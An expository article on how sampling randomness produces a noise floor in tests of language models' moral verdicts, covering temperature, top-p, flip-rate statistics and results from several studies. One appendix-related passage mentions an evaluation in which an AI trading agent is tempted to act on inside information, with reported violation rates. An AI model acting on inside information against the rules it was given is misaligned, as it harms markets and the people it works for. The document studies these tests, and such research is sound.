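# Sampling Randomness as a Noise Floor in Tests of Language-Model Moral Deliberation

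## How chance enters a model's moral answer

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes one small piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The resulting variation is called sampling randomness. It is often harmless, as when two answers about the boiling point of water differ in phrasing but give the same number. On a moral question, the conclusion itself can change. Researchers who study moral deliberation in these models therefore ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the verdicts vary. They call that amount the noise floor and compare other effects with it.

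In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, and 687 clear-cut ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models chose each option about half the time, according to *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a plain-language account by two of the researchers, Shi and Scherrer (2024). If a model splits evenly on one fixed wording, a person who asks the same question twice has an even chance of getting opposite advice.

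A model's answer to the trolley problem can also vary by chance. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the same prompt about the problem 1,000 times, with the same model version and settings. The prompt asked whether to pull the lever, and demanded a Yes or No and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered Yes 303 times ("Yes, 1 person will die.") and No 207 times ("No, 5 people will die."). It discussed the problem without committing itself in 353 replies and refused in 137. Two replies picked at random would be a Yes and a No about one time in eight.

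### From scores to words

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular, so a formula turns them into probabilities:

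$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

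Suppose a model's next token will be its verdict, and only two tokens have any real chance, "permissible" and "wrong", with "permissible" one logit ahead. The formula then gives "permissible" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$. The network computes the same two logits whatever the value of $T$, but this probability rises from 0.73 at $T=1$ to 0.88 at $T=0.5$, where dividing by $T$ doubles the gap, and to 0.99995 at $T=0.1$. "Wrong" would therefore turn up about 27 times in 100 tries at $T=1$, but only about once in 22,000 at $T=0.1$.

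Something still has to choose a token from these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one, and in the example it would return "permissible" every time. This is what "temperature zero" means in practice: the formula would divide by zero at $T=0$, so software switches to the greedy rule. (Some variation survives even there, because of the way providers' hardware processes many users' requests together.)

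The usual alternative is to sample. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes sampling as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1. Each token gets a stretch of the line as long as its probability. At $T=1$, "permissible" covers 0 to 0.73 and "wrong" covers the rest. The software draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains that number, so 0.41 yields "permissible" and 0.80 yields "wrong".

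The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that produces a long, random-looking series from one starting number, called the seed. With the same seed and everything else held fixed, the series repeats and so does the answer, word for word. A new seed gives a new series, which is applied to the same probabilities. Temperature changes the probabilities. At $T=0.5$ the boundary between the two tokens moves from 0.73 to 0.88, so with the same seed, the draw of 0.80 that used to give "wrong" now gives "permissible".

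Most systems also trim the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. The best-known method is top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The aim was better prose. Working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Holtzman and colleagues found that always searching for the most probable text led to repetitive loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. Drawing from the full vocabulary could make a passage incoherent, because tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable but together come up fairly often.

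The trimming is meant to make text read better, but it can also remove a moral verdict entirely. In the example, both tokens survive with $p=0.9$. With $p=0.7$, only "permissible" survives, because its probability of 0.73 already meets the threshold, and the chance of "wrong" falls from 27% to zero.

Hydari and Iqbal stress that, under controlled conditions, the network computes logits from text deterministically, and deliberate randomness enters only when the software picks a token. They say the same of "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Two chains may differ just because the software drew different tokens, without the network having searched at random among lines of argument.

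### One answer, many possible verdicts

Each chosen token joins the text that the next logits depend on, so an early draw can affect everything after it. A dilemma in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) can illustrate this. It comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. A man had often seen caffeine bring on his girlfriend's anxiety. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and nudged her to reconsider, and she felt judged.

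Suppose a model explains itself before giving a verdict. In 60% of runs (the figures are invented), the explanation happens to open with the girlfriend's right to decide for herself, and the model then blames the man 90% of the time. In the other 40%, it opens with her health, and the model then blames him only 20% of the time. Over many runs, it blames him in $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$ of cases, a rate no one could guess from a single response.

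Scherrer and colleagues gave the general definition. The probability of a verdict is the summed probability of every token sequence that expresses it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the verdict, and $c(a)$ the set of all sequences $s$ that amount to that verdict. "Yes", "Yes, 1." and a paragraph ending in favour of the lever all count towards the same total. Nobody can add up the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal work out, there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations only twenty tokens long. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated it by repetition. They asked the question many times at $T=1$, sorted each reply under one of the two actions by a fixed rule, and took the share of replies that fell under each. That share is the verdict rate.

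A prompt has a distribution of verdicts, and one answer is a single draw from it. An estimate of how often the model gives a verdict can only be 0% or 100% if it comes from one draw, whatever the true rate is. How much this matters depends on the model and the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), identical moral prompts sent again days or weeks later got the same answer between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time, depending on the model.

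The share of Yes answers can hold steady even as individual answers vary. In Himmelreich's thousand trolley replies, each consecutive batch of 250 was between 30.0% and 30.4% Yes. That range is oddly narrow, since independent draws in batches of that size would typically stray about three points from the true rate. But when Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same model version nine days later, only 14 replies in 100 were Yes. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or serving systems, which users can't see. A distribution of verdicts therefore describes a model as its provider runs it at a given time, and reruns (the same model, prompt and settings, asked again) are safest when done close together.

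A verdict rate applies only to one exact wording. Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in either order, and computed the verdict rate for each form separately before averaging. The average depends on how much weight each form gets. They left that choice to the analyst because there is no natural way to say how often real users would use each phrasing.

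### Changing something slight

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported early evidence of inconsistency in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. But the prompts differed in wording, so the contradiction could have come from the wording, random sampling, or both.

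Perturbation experiments try to distinguish moral verdicts that rest on the facts of a case from those that depend on incidental details of its presentation. The experimenter asks a model for a verdict, changes something slight, and asks again. If the verdict changes when the edit has no moral bearing, it depended at least partly on the presentation. If it stays the same through many such edits, that is some reason to think it rests on the facts.

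The inference holds only if the change is morally irrelevant, which has to be checked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model edit 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways, then asked two people to review 100 of the edited versions. Both judged that the core conflict had survived in all 100. The answers must also change more than they do when the same prompt is rerun. Someone who gave GPT-4o Himmelreich's trolley prompt once, then again with a remark about the weather, might see the answer change from Yes to No and attribute this to the remark, but one pair of replies in eight splits that way with no edit.

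For this reason, some experiments compare whole distributions of answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether one may break a promise to prevent significant harm. The experimenters measure how the model's answers spread over the scale, apply social pressure, such as a persuasive argument, and then measure the spread again. This can reveal that the model has become less certain even if its most common answer stays the same.

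The table uses the tea dilemma to illustrate the changes that experimenters make, ordered from those that look weakest to those that look strongest. The examples are made up, but most follow types of edit that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

| Kind of change | Example | What differs in the text the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Send the identical prompt again | Nothing |
| Surface edit | Add that it was raining that afternoon | A detail with no moral bearing |
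| Order or protocol | Ask for the explanation before the verdict, or move the instructions elsewhere | How the question is put; the story stays the same |
| Narrative viewpoint | Replace "I" with "the main person" | The telling, from beginning to end; the events stay the same |
| Premise | Add that she had asked him to stop her drinking caffeine | A fact that bears on who is at fault |

For the changes at the bottom of the table, a different verdict is no longer a fault. If the girlfriend had asked for his help, a good judge would take that into account. The categories are less distinct than the rows suggest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested added sentences, such as an admission that the narrator has reacted this way before, and they grant that a changed verdict there might be a reasonable response to new information. They also acknowledge that a shift of viewpoint can subtly alter who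 seems to be acting or how close the people seem. Even plainly irrelevant material is worth testing. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments that place unrelated text before a dilemma to see whether the model's choice changes.

A new seed seems to be the weakest change of all because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Any edit to the prompt, even one about rain, can change the logits and therefore the distribution of verdicts. A new seed only takes another draw from the same distribution, and it has no apparent bearing on whether a man should have questioned a cup of tea. Temperature and top-p don't fit clearly into any row of the table because they leave the prompt unchanged, as a seed does, but change the probabilities.

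The ranking, though, reflects how different the inputs look to a human reader, and whether verdicts shift in the same order has to be measured. A reader barely notices whether a question ends "Yes or No" or "No or Yes", but the change may still affect a model's logits. The seed's place in the ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the model's output depends on what it has already written as well as on the prompt. In the tea example, a new seed leaves the prompt unchanged but can determine whether the explanation opens with the girlfriend's autonomy or her health. The man's chance of being blamed is 90% after the first opening and 20% after the second.

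## What a noise floor is and how to compute one

The term "noise floor" comes from electronics, where it means the reading an instrument gives when there is no signal. For a language model, it is how much its verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun.

Researchers use several formulas to measure that change, and one formula can give a value almost three times as large as another for the same replies. Whether an edit's effect exceeds the noise floor may therefore depend on the formula.

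### Unstable verdicts and uncertain rates

People use "noise floor" for both the chance that a single verdict changes on a rerun and the error in an estimated verdict rate. In Himmelreich's sample of a thousand GPT-4o replies to one trolley prompt, two replies picked at random fall into different groups (Yes, No, undecided or refusal) 72% of the time. Collecting another million replies would reduce the error in that estimate, but it wouldn't make GPT-4o's verdict less likely to change on a rerun.

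The error in a verdict rate does shrink with more reruns. Suppose a model gives a certain verdict with probability $p$, and score each reply 1 if it gives that verdict and 0 if not. One score has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

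In Himmelreich's data, 30.3% of replies are Yes. If that is the true rate, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with ten reruns, 4.6 with a hundred and 1.5 with a thousand. Halving the error takes four times as many reruns. For any number of reruns, the error is largest when the true rate is 50%.

The formula misleads when every rerun gives the same verdict. If the verdict is "permissible" in all ten replies, the estimated rate is 100% and the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a model that gives a different verdict a quarter of the time would still produce ten "permissible" verdicts in a row about once in 18 attempts. At the usual 95% level, ten unanimous reruns rule out only rates of differing verdicts above 26%, while a hundred rule out rates above 3%.

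Someone who asks for advice once should care about the chance of a flip, while a researcher comparing averages should care about the error in the rate. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured both for language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Each judge ran at temperature zero and repeated every comparison ten times. On a set of 500 user prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9%. But when Ayyagari added up its verdicts to rank ten chatbots, every leading group, including the top three and top five, had the same members in all ten repeats. Averaging helped less with two noisier judges, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which reshuffled their own top three or top five in roughly half of the pairs of repeats.

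An average flip rate also doesn't show how the flips are distributed. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where it ever changed its answer, which implies that it always gave the same answer on roughly seven in eight comparisons. A moral test with a 5% floor could likewise contain many dilemmas with slightly unstable answers or a few with nearly random ones.

### Ways of counting disagreement

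*Pairwise disagreement* is the probability that two reruns of the same dilemma give different verdicts. If only two verdicts have any real chance, and the model gives the one it favours with probability $q$, pairwise disagreement is $2q(1-q)$. With more than two verdicts, it is one minus the sum of their squared probabilities, which gives the 72% above.

*Three-run disagreement* is the chance that three reruns are not unanimous. All three agree with probability $q^3+(1-q)^3$, so they disagree with probability $3q(1-q)$. This is one and a half times the pairwise figure, because a two-to-one split counts as one full disagreement for the dilemma, while only two of the three pairs disagree.

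Many experiments instead count departures from a fixed reference, usually the modal verdict, which is the most common one over several reruns. If the reference is the verdict the model is most likely to give, a fresh run departs from it with probability $1-q$. If the reference is only the majority of three runs, it will sometimes be a less likely verdict, and the probability becomes $q(1-q)[1+4q(1-q)]$.

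*Normalized entropy* measures how evenly the verdicts spread over the available categories:

$$\mathrm{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of reruns in category $k$. The result is 0 when every rerun agrees and 1 when all categories are equally common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it with five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict. With five categories, an even split between two verdicts scores only 0.43, so a value of 0.4 can sound moderate even when the reruns are split almost evenly between two verdicts. Estimates from few reruns also tend to be too low, because rare verdicts may not appear.

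| Probability of the favoured verdict | Two reruns differ | Three reruns not unanimous | Fresh run departs from the favoured verdict | Fresh run departs from the majority of three | Normalized entropy, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 14% | 5% | 6% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 10% | 12% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 56% | 25% | 33% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0.43 |

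A model that gives its most common verdict nine times in ten thus has a floor of 10% or 27%, depending on the column. Both figures are correct, but an effect can only be compared with a floor measured the same way.

Some providers reveal next-token probabilities, which let an experimenter compute the noise floor without reruns. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models to begin each reply to a moral questionnaire with a rating from 0 to 5. The probabilities of the six digits give the mean rating and its variance. For the smallest model variants, they compared these results with 50 sampled replies to each prompt at each of three temperatures and found good agreement. The rating must come first because an explanation written before it would change the probabilities from run to run.

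### Matching the floor to the effect

A matched floor uses the same statistic as the effect it is compared with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main figures show how much this can matter. Trivial edits to their Reddit dilemmas, such as a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. They compared this rate with a noise floor of 8.3%, averaged over four models, and concluded that the edits flipped verdicts about as often as chance.

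The 7.5% is the share of edited texts whose verdict differed from the modal verdict across three runs of the original. The 8.3% is the share of dilemmas on which those three runs were not unanimous. Three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from the mode, so 8.3% is too high a noise floor to compare with the 7.5%.

The formulas above allow a correction, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't make one. An edit with no effect is simply a fresh run, which departs from the favoured verdict with probability $1-q$. Dividing by the three-run figure gives

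$$\frac{1-q}{3q(1-q)} = \frac{1}{3q}$$

This ratio is one third when the model almost always gives the same verdict and two thirds when its verdicts are evenly split. Using the majority of three as the reference changes the values in between but not these two limits. The limits hold for each dilemma, so they also hold for any mixture of stable and unstable dilemmas. The matched floor is therefore between one third and two thirds of 8.3%, or about 2.8% to 5.5%, which is below the 7.5% for trivial edits.

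A second set of reruns in their paper provides a check. For 200 of the dilemmas, they collected 15 responses from each model and reported the mean normalized entropy. One dissenting response out of 15 gives an entropy of 0.15 and a departure rate of 6.7%, while an eight-to-seven split gives 0.43 and 47%. We can use these two extremes to convert each model's mean entropy into another range for the matched floor.

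| Model | Flips after trivial edits | Reported floor (three runs not unanimous) | Matched floor, from three runs | Matched floor, from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 1.9–4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 2.4–6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 4.1–10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 6.9–17.1% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 3.8–9.5% |

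On the three-run data, the effect of trivial edits exceeds the matched floor overall and for every model except DeepSeek. On the entropy data, Qwen and the overall figure also fall inside the range, perhaps because those 200 dilemmas were harder than average. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the effect exceeds the matched floor on both calculations, and even the reported, unmatched floor. The 8.3% average obscured this because DeepSeek's and Qwen's answers vary between identical runs much more often.

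The correction assumes that reruns are independent and that each dilemma has only two possible verdicts. The second assumption is more doubtful because there are five verdict categories, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva had to drop only 40 of their 2,939 dilemmas for producing three different verdicts in three runs. If three verdicts were equally likely, the ratio would rise from two thirds to three quarters, and three quarters of 8.3% is 6.2%, still below 7.5%.

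So the irrelevant edits probably change some verdicts, at least in GPT-4.1 and Claude. The effect is small, at two to five extra flips per hundred in the three-run data. The correction also widens the gap between the floor and the much larger effect of retelling a story from another viewpoint.

An experimenter can avoid these conversions by running the original prompt again and treating the result as if the prompt had been edited. The share of these dummy edits that "flip" is the matched floor. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used a similar control to study how models respond when a user pushes back. They replayed a question, the model's answer and one scripted line of challenge, then replayed the same exchange without the challenge. Chance affects both versions, so the difference in their flip rates estimates the challenge's effect.

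Another approach is to subtract the floor. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning and defined

$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{flip after rewording}) - P(\text{two identical reruns differ})$$

Subtracting the noise floor reversed the order of two judges ranked by sensitivity to rewording. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed after about 8% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5's after about 4%. But GPT-5.4-mini's verdict also changed on 6.8% of identical reruns, even at temperature zero, against 0.7% for Haiku. That left an excess of 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, which could be chance, and 3.6 for Haiku. When Weng and colleagues increased the reruns from three to six, no judge's rerun disagreement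 changed by more than 0.4 points. Such stability is expected if the rate is a property of the judge.

Excess flip rates have a blind spot, however. Let $p$ be the rate of "unsafe" verdicts under the original policy and $p'$ the rate under the reworded one. One run of each will disagree with probability $p(1-p')+p'(1-p)$. Subtracting the original's own disagreement, $2p(1-p)$, leaves

$$(p'-p)(1-2p)$$

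The excess flip rate is zero if the judge was evenly split on the original prompt, even when an edit moves the rate from 50% to 90%. It can be negative when an edit makes the judge more consistent, and several of Weng and colleagues' estimates are slightly below zero, though chance could explain those. Rerunning the edited prompt as well and subtracting the average of the two self-disagreements fixes this. The result is $(p'-p)^2$, which is zero only if the edit left the rate unchanged. In the example it is 0.16, the square of the 40-point shift.

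### Separating wordings from reruns

Flip counts compare prompts two at a time. When an experimenter has many wordings of one case and several reruns of each, variances are more convenient. The law of total variance divides the overall variation into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w]\big)$$

$Y$ is 1 if a reply gives the verdict in question and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the wording. The first term is the within-wording variance: take the variation among reruns of each exact prompt, then average over prompts. The second is the between-wording variance, which is how much the verdict rate itself moves from one wording to another. Writing $p_w$ for the verdict rate under wording $w$ and $\bar p$ for the average rate, the law becomes

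$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(1-p_w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)$$

Suppose three models each judge one case in two wordings, and each answers "permissible" half the time overall, so each has a total variance of 0.25. The first model is evenly split on both wordings, so all of its variance is within wordings. The second answers "permissible" 20% of the time on one wording and 80% on the other, which gives a variance of 0.16 within wordings and 0.09 between them. The third always answers "permissible" to one wording and never to the other, so reruns of the same wording always match and all of its variance is between wordings.

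Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied the same law to test questions instead of wordings. Averaging over more replies reduces the variation among answers to one question, Wang points out, but leaves the differences between questions as they were. For wordings, this means that if an experimenter reruns a single prompt $n$ times, the result differs from the average over all wordings with variance

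$$\mathrm{Var}_w(p_w) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_w[p_w(1-p_w)]}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. For the second model above, a thousand reruns of the first wording would give a rate of 20%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The average over both wordings is 50%.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used models to rate safety and political ideology and found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for choices such as the wording and the rating model. Collecting more data narrowed the conventional intervals without moving them closer to the true value, so they missed it more often. In the safety ratings, the choice of rating model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording for less than 0.5%.

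Splitting the variance between wording and sampling randomness requires at least two reruns of some wordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions with many harmless alterations, such as typos and paraphrases, but ran each altered version only once. It attributed up to half of a model's variance to the alterations. As the paper acknowledges, that share also includes any variation that plain reruns would have produced, so it is an upper limit on the alterations' effect.

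Costa and colleagues collected the reruns needed to compute a noise floor. They asked 15 models to answer the 30 items of their questionnaire in the role of each of 100 characters, ten times per character. Among reruns for one character, the typical spread in a rating ranged from about 0.01 points on the six-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3 for the least consistent models. The spread in average ratings between characters was 0.66 to 1.04 points. Switching characters changes the content of the prompt, however, so a model playing its parts well would not answer identically as a priest and as an anarchist.

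Even with reruns, estimated verdict rates will differ a little between wordings by chance. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, remove this part before scoring a model's stability. They put models in charge of simulated tasks, such as monitoring a chemical plant that springs a leak while the operator's instructions are to wait for legal review. Each task came in five paraphrases at each of five levels of seriousness, with 100 runs per combination. For each level they compute the spread of the verdict rates $\hat p_k$ across the $K$ paraphrases and subtract the expected sampling error:

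$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\right)$$

Suppose five paraphrases produce rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The observed variance $s^2$ is 0.00625. With 100 runs per paraphrase, chance should contribute about 0.0025, which leaves 0.00375, a real standard deviation of about six percentage points. If the same rates came from 20 runs each, chance alone would contribute about 0.0125, more than the observed variance, so there would be no evidence that the paraphrases matter.

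Libert and colleagues average the corrected variance over the levels of seriousness and divide it by the largest value it could take, which is 0.30 for five paraphrases. The score is one minus the square root of the result. A score of 1 means paraphrasing makes no difference. The example, taken as a single level, scores 0.89. Without the correction, a model that splits its verdicts evenly regardless of paraphrasing would look less stable than one that always gives the same verdict.

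The correction is slightly imperfect in both directions. It sets negative variances to zero, so a chance spread that is larger than expected lowers a model's score, but a smaller one doesn't raise it. An evenly split model whose answers didn't depend on the paraphrase would typically score about 0.95 in their design. The correction also subtracts a little too much when paraphrases do matter, because $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the total variance and only the within-wording part is sampling noise. The excess is the between-wording variance, which they want to measure, divided by $n$. That is 1% of the between-wording variance with 100 runs, but it would be 20% with five.

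### Checking a reported floor

The standard error can also show whether a reported noise floor is larger than chance would produce. In an appendix, Libert and colleagues report testing seven models on a scenario that tempts an AI trading agent to act on inside information. They repeated sets of 300 runs six times and found that violation rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between sets. They call this variation a noise floor and note that lowering the temperature did not reduce it.

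With 300 runs per set and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of six independent estimates averages about 2.5 standard errors, or 7 points. For a true rate of 5%, the average gap is 3 points. When the true rate is near 50%, roughly one in seven groups of six estimates would have a gap of at least 10 points by chance. Libert and colleagues don't say whether their figures of 3 to 10 points are ranges of this kind. If they are, most of the variation could be finite-sample error, which would shrink with more runs per set. If they are standard deviations, the upper figure is more than three times what chance predicts, and something else must have varied between sets.

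Finite-sample error would also explain why temperature made no difference. The standard error depends on the verdict rate and the number of runs, so temperature affects it only by changing the rate. This doesn't mean that verdicts at temperature zero are reproducible. If a model breaks the rules in 5% of identical runs at that setting, its verdict still varies between runs, even if the experimenter knows the 5% precisely.

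The same check can reveal a change too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The share of Yes answers fell by 16 percentage points between Himmelreich's two sets of trolley replies, collected nine days apart. If the replies were independent, the standard error of that difference is 3.8 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors.

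## How often models contradict themselves on the same moral question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the most detailed measurement of how often models contradict themselves on everyday moral questions when rerun. They ran each of 2,939 Reddit dilemmas three times per model at a temperature of 0.4. The share of dilemmas on which a model's three verdicts were not unanimous ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 in between.

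The four models ranked in the same order when each answered 200 of the dilemmas 15 times. Mean normalized entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is about what it would get if one of its 15 answers differed from the other 14 on every dilemma.

Some changes of verdict matter more than others to the person asking. If the verdict moves from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is", the narrator is still to blame. Of 78 flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva classified in the 15-response data, 43 did not change whether the narrator was to blame. The other 35, nearly half, reversed the answer to that question, which was the one the narrator had asked. Of these, 15 moved towards blame and 20 towards exoneration, which is close to the even split that chance would produce.

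Changing the model affected verdicts much more than rerunning it. Two different models disagreed on 29% of dilemmas on average. Dividing the three-run figures by 1.5 converts them to the chance that two runs of the same model disagree, which is 3% to 9%.

### Newer models

Several 2026 studies repeated moral questions on more recent models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, three times each with reasoning mode on and three times with it off. Depending on the model and mode, the two-way verdict varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 scenarios. Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its answer, such as utilitarian or deontological, and that label varied on 4 to 22 scenarios. A model can therefore repeat its verdict while citing a different theory, although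 six possible labels leave more room for variation than two verdicts.

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested eight models on choices between two values, such as security and self-direction, and repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later. The models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Each prompt named the two values, a profession, the severity of the consequences and a deadline, and told the model to invent a fitting case before choosing. A model could therefore have changed its answer because it had invented a different case.

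The table converts these results to one statistic, the chance that two reruns differ.

| Study | What the model chose | Temperature | Reruns | Chance that two reruns differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Who is at fault, from five options | 0.4 | 3, plus 15 on 200 dilemmas | 2.6–8.9% |
| Madur | One of two verdicts | 0 for three models, provider's default for two | 3 | 0–4.7% |
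| Lee | One of two values | 0 | 2, three to four weeks apart | 1.4–8.3% |

Lee's models varied about as much at a temperature of zero as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's did at 0.4. The studies used different models and questions, so this comparison doesn't show that temperature is unimportant. Lee's runs were also three to four weeks apart, and providers may have changed the models between them, as Himmelreich suspected with the trolley prompt. Lee's figures could therefore overstate the variation due to chance alone.

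Ratings vary more than two-way verdicts. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated responsibility in healthcare cases, ten times per condition. For each of seven questions, the researchers calculated how often each model gave its most common rating. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Two reruns can't match more often than the most common answer occurs, so for the median model they would differ at least 16% to 37% of the time. Many of those differences may be too small to count as contradictions, such as a move from 4 to 5 on a scale of responsibility.

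The researchers compare their percentages with chance baselines of 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one. Those baselines are too low, because the most common of ten random ratings will nearly always exceed an equal share. On average, it accounts for 38% of the answers with five options and 32% with seven. The models' figures are still well above those averages.

### Differences between model families

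Costa and colleagues had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 characters. They define robustness as one divided by the typical spread of a rating across ten reruns. At a temperature of 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Grok 4. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, and size had no clear effect.

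The size of this gap depends on the temperature. In the five OpenAI models whose token probabilities Costa and colleagues could see, robustness fell quickly as temperature rose, and the models became more alike. The temperature formula explains why, since a very low temperature magnifies differences in how strongly models favor their top rating. Suppose a rating of 4 leads a rating of 3 by one logit in one model and by 0.2 logits in another, and all other ratings have negligible probability. At $T=1$ the two models give the lower rating 27% and 45% of the time, and the second model's spread is only 1.1 times the first's. At $T=0.1$ the first model almost never gives the lower rating, while the second still does 12% of the time. The second model's spread is now 48 times the first's, although neither model's logits have changed.

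Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, also found that the model mattered more than the moral topic. They gave 32 open models 9,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Each scenario isolated one contrast, such as young against old or more people against fewer. They started the reply with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2", instead of rerunning the prompts. They define confidence as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the larger of the two probabilities.

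Confidence converts exactly into rerun disagreement at $T=1$:

$$P(\text{two reruns differ}) = 2p(1-p) = \frac{1-(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

Two reruns differ 10% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 and 40% of the time at 0.2. Most Gemma models were highly confident and most Llama models much less so, and each model's confidence was usually similar across all nine contrasts. The strength of people's preferences varies more across contrasts. They strongly favour saving the larger group but are divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. The method measures only an immediate choice. If a model wrote an explanation first, its probabilities could differ from run to run.

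### What has changed since 2023

Scherrer and colleagues found that language models mostly chose the commonsense action in clear-cut cases, but the even splits in ambiguous scenarios made inconsistency look normal for these models. Shi and Scherrer noted an exception in four large proprietary models with extensive training on human preferences. Each chose one action with high probability across different phrasings, and the four tended to favour the same actions. Shi and Scherrer suggested that this training might instil firm preferences even where common sense gives no obvious answer.

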